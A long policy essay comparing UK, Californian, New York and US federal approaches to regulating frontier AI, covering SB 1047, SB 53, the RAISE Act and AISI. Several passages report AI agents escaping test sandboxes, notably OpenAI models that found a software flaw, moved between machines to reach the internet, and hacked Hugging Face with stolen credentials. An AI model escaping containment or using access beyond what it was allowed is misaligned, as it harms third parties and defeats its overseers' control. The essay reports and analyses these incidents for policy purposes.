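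Ministers told critics that the central team would find the gaps, and that the government could legislate if monitoring showed a need. In February 2024 they also announced £10 million to build regulators' AI expertise, and asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. The funding addressed the complaint about capacity, but it was small compared with the more than £1.5 billion the government had committed to supercomputers in 2023. It also did not help regulators that had the expertise but lacked the legal power.

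### Why the same government led on frontier safety

On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set out both halves of the policy in a speech. He said the UK would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. He also objected to AI companies "marking their own homework", and announced the institute that became AISI.

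These positions are fairly compatible, because the white paper was mostly about uses of AI, which already had regulators, while nobody regulated frontier models. Sunak dealt with those models through state expertise and voluntary agreements. Testing a model takes skilled staff and a cooperative developer, and at Bletchley the leading companies agreed to share their most powerful models with governments. Taxpayers would fund the institute, so developers had little to object to. The tests were also a way for lawmakers to gain the understanding Sunak said they lacked.

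Sunak also made a new version of the enabling claim. He said that "the future of AI is safe AI", and that by leading on it Britain would attract more jobs and investment. The white paper had claimed that trust makes people adopt AI, whereas Sunak was claiming that safety expertise makes companies choose one country over another. His claim would be very hard to verify, because companies also choose locations for their engineers, electricity and taxes, and London already had plenty of AI engineers before the safety institute was set up.

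The arrangement's weakness was that it relied on companies continuing to cooperate. The government came close to conceding this in its February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Donelan now called the approach "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". The response sets out a "pro-innovation case for further targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose models. The government thought those organisations should be accountable for making their models safe enough, while sector regulators continued to deal with how people use them. The requirements would have addressed the problem of the shared faulty model and left nearly every British AI company alone.

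The UK government wrote that AI "will ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". But it set no date, and said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". There is a decent argument for waiting, because a bad early rule could do harm and be hard to remove. But nobody outside government could tell whether the government's condition had been met, so a minister could give the same answer every year.

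### Labour's promise and the missing bill

Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* reports persistent rumours before the 2024 election that the Conservatives were drafting a law to make the voluntary safety tests compulsory. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". So by mid-2024 both main parties accepted, at least in principle, that those companies would need binding rules.

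The promise began to soften almost immediately. In the King's Speech of July 2024, when the monarch read out the government's plans for new laws, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* (Deniston, Edwards and Bond) reported the wording that day. The official briefing notes listed no AI bill. In February 2025, the month the UK refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

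Labour's growth policy moved much faster. In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations. Most were about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford called the UK's pro-innovation approach a source of strength compared with more regulated countries, and urged the government to preserve it. He wanted the government to continue supporting AISI and every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth, but he did not ask regulators to report on the harms they had prevented.

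Clifford suggested a more radical step in case these measures proved too weak. A central body with a "higher risk tolerance" than the sector regulators could license trials of AI products, overriding the regulators' rules. In October 2025 ministers proposed a similar scheme, the AI Growth Lab. In this economy-wide sandbox, the government could relax particular rules temporarily and under supervision. Ministers said some protections, including safety and workers' rights, would stay in place.

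The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) reported. It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill with economy-wide sandbox powers, according to DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026). These powers to relax existing duties were the AI measure closest to becoming law, two years after Labour promised new duties for AI developers.

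The evidence for sandboxes is better than the evidence for most claims in this debate, but it is limited. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* quotes the government as saying that a scheme at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, helped firms launch faster and raise more capital. Some of that effect may come from selection, since a regulator that picks promising firms will see them do well. Most financial firms also need permission to operate, so supervised permission is useful to them. A frontier developer needs no permission to release a model in Britain and would gain little from a sandbox.

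### The return of the question in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself all reported incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, acted in ways their operators had not intended. One agent broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 7 September that existing best practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. His statement is reassuring about the technology but much less so about voluntary measures, because the organisations involved were among the most expert in the world and had not followed that practice.

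Narayan still said that seizing the opportunity of AI "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology itself". But the government was becoming more open to regulation. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not "look to law alone".

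He supported this with the example of Parliament's laws to protect children in mills, which achieved little until the government appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. He concluded that laws need expert institutions. The lesson is sound, but Britain was in the opposite position on frontier AI in 2026. It had more than a hundred technical specialists at AISI but no law for them to enforce, whereas the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

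AISI's access to models looked fragile that same week. The White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision, according to press reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Narayan told Parliament that Britain had managed to "retain" its pre-release access after talks with the companies and the US government (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

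Ministers chose to act through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Narayan said he was considering how the bill could address loss of control and near-miss reporting. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the UK's first real power over frontier developers will come from security law, much as Biden's reporting duty did. What developers must do will depend on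 regulations that ministers have yet to write.

### What "pro-innovation" prevented

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's approach. These include the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model or halt its release, of independent verification of developers' safety claims, and of compulsory incident reporting. AISI could only request these things.

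The committee argued for this position from the white paper's own premises, writing that the UK must spread AI through its economy to gain the benefits and that "this will not happen if AI is not trusted". Donelan had used the same reasoning to defend principles without a statute, whereas the committee used it to call for legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. The claim that adoption depends on trust is compatible with both positions, because it leaves open which measures people would find reassuring.

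The "pro-innovation" label does not fully explain the ten gaps. The Conservatives had made a case for binding rules while using it, and Labour promised such rules in its manifesto. American pressure and a shortage of parliamentary time probably mattered too. But the label did make delay easy to defend, because it put the burden of justification on anyone proposing a new law. Labour was willing to legislate against particular uses of AI, such as making intimate images of people without their consent, but it did not legislate on the models themselves.

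On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer, gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. He credited Sunak with creating AISI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation before the UK's 2027 G20 presidency, and did not announce a domestic law.

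Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why he did not want one. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also rejected compulsory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). His main worry was that regulation might mean Britain had "lost access to the frontier models" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). The most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China.

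In the 2023 white paper, ministers feared that rules would burden British innovators, but by 2026 the fear was that foreign companies would stop selling to British customers. The risk is real but probably smaller than Reynolds implied. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, less than four months after its British launch, once it had answered a privacy regulator's questions. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have not driven out the leading American developers either. Requiring incident reports would be unlikely to drive them out of Britain, which is a smaller market but a rich one. Compulsory testing before release would be riskier, because the White House had already shown that it might tell American companies not to cooperate.

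## California's move from liability to transparency

In September 2025 California imposed binding duties on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, a step British ministers had promised and then postponed. A year earlier Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers if their models caused a disaster. The law he signed instead, SB 53, mostly requires developers to publish what they are doing to prevent disasters.

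### SB 1047 and its opponents

The vetoed bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who wrote the bill, had used the title to present safety as compatible with innovation, but opponents still attacked the bill as a threat to innovation.

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Biden's executive order used the same threshold for operations. Before training a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and ensure they could promptly shut the model down, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The official digest on LegiPlex also lists requirements for outside audits, statements of compliance to the state attorney general,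 and incident reports. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks on infrastructure.

The bill backed these duties with liability. The attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Even a developer that followed its own protocol could have lost in court if the protocol was careless.

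Supporters thought these requirements were modest. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI policy, wrote that the required safeguards mostly came down to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". That describes the paperwork well, but the provisions for audits, lawsuits and a ban on dangerous releases went further, and developers had more reason to fear them.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill over concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California and said Congress should handle national security risks. Eight of the state's members of Congress also intervened.

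The warning that companies would leave California was weak, because a company in Texas that offered its models to Californians would have had the same duties. Critics had a better argument about open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The bill partly addressed this by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies under the developer's control. But a developer would still have had to consider what others might do with the weights, and the safest legal choice would have been not to publish them.

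Critics also expected the threshold to go out of date. As training became more efficient, the bill might have covered routine models and missed smaller, more dangerous ones. The final text let a state agency change the number of operations starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill sorted models by size and cost rather than risk. It would have applied strict standards to a large model that answers simple customer questions, but none to a small, specialised model that could help someone design a pathogen. This might give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

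He wrote much less about innovation. He warned that the bill might curtail it and called for "a delicate balance", a version of the balance claim, but did not estimate how much would be lost. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 support a broader law. A bill that covered small but dangerous models and high-risk uses would have reached far more companies than SB 1047, and would have looked more like the EU's AI Act. SB 53, which Newsom later signed, is narrower. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue, and does not consider where a model is used. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of developers, which suggests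 that the cost to the industry mattered more to Newsom than he acknowledged.

### The working group's report

Newsom asked three academics to work out a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill but set out eight principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'".

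The motto is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to repeat during arms talks with the Soviet Union. In arms control, verification meant inspectors visited missile sites. In the California report, trust means relying on developers' expertise, and verification means someone independent checks their safety claims.

The case for disclosure starts from how little outsiders know, since developers had not settled on norms for what to publish about their training data, safety practices, testing or effects on users. A legislature that prescribes safeguards without this information may choose the wrong ones and then find them hard to remove. If it requires disclosure first, it can write better rules later, and buyers and researchers can use the information in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues call this "evidence-generating policy". They also count simulations, adversarial tests and historical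 comparisons as evidence, so they think the state can act before people get hurt.

Three historical cases support the argument. Tobacco companies hid research on the harms of smoking from customers for decades. Oil company scientists projected global warming quite accurately while their employers publicly cast doubt on it. The early internet's designers made choices that later engineers and regulators found hard to undo.

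The first two cases show both the value and the limits of disclosure. The public learned about the harms of tobacco mostly from independent studies, and about the industry's deception from documents that lawsuits forced the companies to hand over. A tobacco company required only to publish summaries of its own research would still have had plenty of room to mislead. The cases support verification more than trust, and even support liability to some extent, which California was about to drop.

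The working group also made the enabling claim, writing that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". It cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent felt optimistic or excited. It suggested that carefully designed policies could reassure those who were worried. The survey measured only how people felt about generative AI, so it does not show that developers' risk reports would reassure them.

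### From the report to SB 53

Wiener's second bill began in early 2025 as a modest measure on whistleblowers and public computing power. On 9 July he added transparency duties for the largest companies, based on the report's "trust, but verify" approach (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Senate passed the final version 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*).

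The bill lost part of its "verify" half before it became law. The July version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The law's opening findings repeat several of the working group's principles almost word for word, but they also reflect this change. The working group's report lists "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments for transparency, while the same sentence in the law (GovBuddy, *SB 53*) omits third-party evaluations. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

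### What SB 53 requires

The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

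The duties cover catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from a biased medical system is therefore not covered, regardless of the number of patients affected.

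SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors, for example, but it may use them very little. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

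All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than basic product details, including the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with new models. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

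Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This reporting requirement is sensible because a company may use its strongest model internally for months before release, and a model it never releases needs no transparency report. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

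All frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
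- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The whistleblower rules protect employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion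 of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the publication and reporting rules, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. That amount is negligible for the biggest developers, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

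SB 53 also calls for a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others access to expensive hardware. The cluster would preferably be housed within the University of California, and the consortium would deliver its plan by 1 January 2027. CalCompute was the only item under the heading "Innovation" in the announcement of the law, but it had no funding yet, and this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it.

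### Two developers

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a chatbot with 8 × 10^25 operations. That is below the threshold, but the company then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above the threshold, so the company is a large frontier developer and has all the duties above. If it had $80 million in revenue, it would still have to publish the short report, report critical incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights, but it would face no civil penalty for failing to report an incident.

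A drug company with $3 billion in revenue that uses 10^24 operations to train a model on DNA sequences has none of these duties, because that is a hundredth of the threshold. Under the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order, the company would have had to report to the federal government in 2024. Its model is also an example of what Newsom worried about in his veto message, a specialised model that may be more dangerous than a big general one.

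The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Its recommendations could address the problem, but they take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

### Comparison of the two bills

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations |
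| Who has the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care | Must exist, be public and match what the company does |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
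| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | For violations that cause harm, 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

The change from liability to transparency is clearest when something goes wrong. A developer might publish a thin framework, follow it exactly and report its test results honestly, and its model might still help someone attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a careful company would have done more. Under SB 53, the developer would have complied with the law as long as it reported the attack on time, though people might still sue it under older laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

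### The wording at the signing

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) calls the state "a world leader in safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Eight months earlier, Trump had revoked the federal order with "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. In a separate signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom wrote about shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

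In the announcement, Newsom made the enabling claim by saying the law "builds public trust", and the balance claim by saying it "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. The light-burden claim is in the law itself, where legislators say they want to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

In the announcement of SB 53, Newsom and Wiener both used the phrase "commonsense guardrails". Neither called the law "light-touch", and the term does not appear in its text, though it would be a reasonable description. Calling the law light-touch would invite the question of whether it does anything, whereas common sense is hard to campaign against. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, criticized the law's lightness, remarking to Fortune (2026) on "how low the floor SB 53 sets".

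AI companies were much friendlier to SB 53 than to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying it preferred disclosure to SB 1047's technical mandates. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law a positive step towards balanced regulation. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with a federal agency. The final law allows a narrower version of this, in which the Office of Emergency Services may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own.

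Trade groups were more hostile. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against the bill. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from a third group, CCIA, attributed the 2024 veto to concerns that SB 1047 was "too broadly written and not appropriately risk based". The criticism that it was not appropriately risk based applies equally well to SB 53, which has the same computing threshold.

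### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The claim that it would impose only a light burden has held up well, at least for large developers. Legislators noted in the law that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and a system card that a company would have written anyway can count as its transparency report. OpenAI continued to release new models throughout the year. Direct evidence on staff hours or delays is scarce, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue seems very unlikely to find these duties onerous.

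The first dispute came within six weeks, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". The two disagreed partly about what the framework meant, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The dispute shows that the law gives companies an odd incentive to promise little and in vague language, because ambitious, precise promises are easier to break. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but did not announce a case.

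A more serious test came in July, when several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the evaluation. They then broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own evaluation.

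OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, but SB 53 did not require it to tell the state. Three of the four kinds of critical incident did not apply, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED also points to the exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion applies only to the fourth kind, deception of the developer, and only when the test was designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. A lawyer could argue that the escape was reportable if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the hack fell below the reporting threshold.

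In July Wiener still defended the law as strong, although he said the work was not finished. By September he was saying that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He had a point about reporting, because SB 1047 would have covered incidents in which a model acted on its own and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report this one.

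The number of incidents that companies reported in 2026 is not yet public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong or that few failures met the definition of an incident.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

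Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need SB 53 to act against OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and then served the company with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. It alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and seeks damages and a court order to stop such risky activities.

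Both legal grounds are far older than frontier AI. Local governments in California, for example, used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint. A year after the state chose transparency over liability, its most serious action against an AI developer is a liability case under general laws, which judges will have to extend to cover escaped software agents. SB 1047 would have given both sides clearer rules on what counts as careful testing.

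The suit also raises doubts about how much the state had learned from disclosure. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that every major lab has found similar problems, that the suit appears to single it out, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has decided who is right. But the subpoenas suggest that the documents SB 53 requires did not give the attorney general enough detail.

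### Whether disclosure is enough

Johnston argues that SB 53 sets a low floor because it requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law does not specify which tests to run, how well a model must do, or who should check the results. On this view, it mainly makes existing habits compulsory, so companies that were already careful have little to change, and others can still publish a careless plan.

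Defenders of the law can point out that before 2026 a developer could quietly abandon its framework under commercial pressure, whereas now it has to publish and justify the change, and can be penalized for ignoring what it wrote. Newcomers that exceed both thresholds have to publish a framework too. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, add that the evidence the law generates can ease the dilemma between regulating too early and too late. They describe SB 53 as a critical first step, but want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Some of them also worked on the 2025 report, so they are not neutral judges, which makes their concessions more telling.

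Their argument is fairly convincing for testing. The science of evaluation is immature, and a test that legislators wrote into law in 2025 might well have been useless by late 2026, when models had learned to break out of test environments. The argument is much weaker for incident reports, because recording that a model escaped and attacked another company doesn't require advanced science. If the purpose of SB 53 is to generate evidence, the reporting threshold should be low, because near misses are more common than disasters and a regulator can learn from them before anyone dies. American aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since the 1970s for this reason. California set its threshold so high that it may learn about many failures only after they become catastrophes, or when a company chooses to publish an account of them.

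A lower threshold would add very little work for developers. OpenAI had already investigated the Hugging Face incident and published an account of it, so sending the same text to California's government would have taken an afternoon.

### New York, Illinois and other states

When Newsom signed SB 53, IAPP thought it could be a bellwether for transparency-based laws. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, though the version its legislature had passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, that version applied to models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

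Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Her memo objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's SB 53. They also replaced the cost threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million and lowered the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendments thus moved the act from something like SB 1047 to something like SB 53 before it took effect.

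The New York law is still stricter in places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, so New York can tighten some requirements without a new statute. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

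In 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Disclosure bills have been easier for governors to sign than liability bills, partly because the largest companies had already accepted disclosure.

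Laws in three states may be enough to set a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, since writing one framework is simpler than writing three. If so, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents may matter more in practice than California's 15-day one. But federal law could preempt all of these laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it is preempted.

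## The US federal argument for opportunity over safety

Most officials who used the earlier framings agreed that a government should promote AI safety, but argued about what disadvantages this would bring. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that the focus on safety was itself a disadvantage. The Trump administration based an action plan and several attempts to override state AI laws on this argument, but it continued a fair amount of safety work under other names.

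### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes at the AI Action Summit, whose declaration the United States then declined to sign. He said his subject was "AI opportunity", and not the AI safety that had given the 2023 summit its name. The full transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), contains four premises about safety and regulation:

1. Risk aversion is the wrong response to this technology. Vance said he had never seen a breakthrough that so clearly called for the opposite.
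2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
3. Incumbents, the companies that already dominate the market, often gain from safety rules.
4. Countries win by building power plants and chip factories, and not by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance rejected safety as the main subject of international meetings. He also objected to foreign regulation of American technology companies, saying the United States "cannot and will not accept" it. His examples were the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers how platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and its privacy law, the GDPR. Neither law is about dangerous AI models. He opposed rules on misinformation as well, saying that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from preventing an adult from reading an opinion.

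But Vance did think AI could be dangerous. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from gaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end he described holding one of the Marquis de Lafayette's swords and said that AI, like such weapons, is dangerous in the wrong hands but useful in the right ones. He added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

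Every danger Vance described came from an adversary. He did not mention accidents or loss of control, in which AI can cause harm even when its users mean well. Lin and colleagues distinguish security from safety by whether the harm is intended, and by that distinction Vance kept security and set most of safety aside.

### Support for the premises and objections to them

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, defends the first premise. It praises the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try new technology without asking first and dealing with harms as they appear. This works well when harms are small, visible and reversible. For example, people can stop using a chatbot that writes bad cover letters. The approach works badly when the first failure could be enormous. Vance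 implicitly accepted this when the danger came from foreign governments, because denying dangerous capabilities to adversaries is a precaution against harm that has not happened yet. But danger can also arise without a foreign government, as it did when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

On the second premise, the R Street Institute argued that layers of regulation had discouraged innovation and investment in Europe. Vance correctly said that some companies had blocked European users to avoid the GDPR. He also said that more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world might spend on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that new rules should be based on risk and that governments should rely mainly on existing laws.

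The comparison with Europe is suggestive, but European technology companies also have less venture capital, more expensive energy and a more fragmented market. Vance blamed European energy policy in the same speech. The EU's AI Act can't explain much of the gap, because almost none of it had taken effect by February 2025. The premise is also too easy to agree with, since nobody supports *excessive* regulation. Using it against a particular law requires showing that the law is excessive, and Vance didn't discuss any AI safety law.

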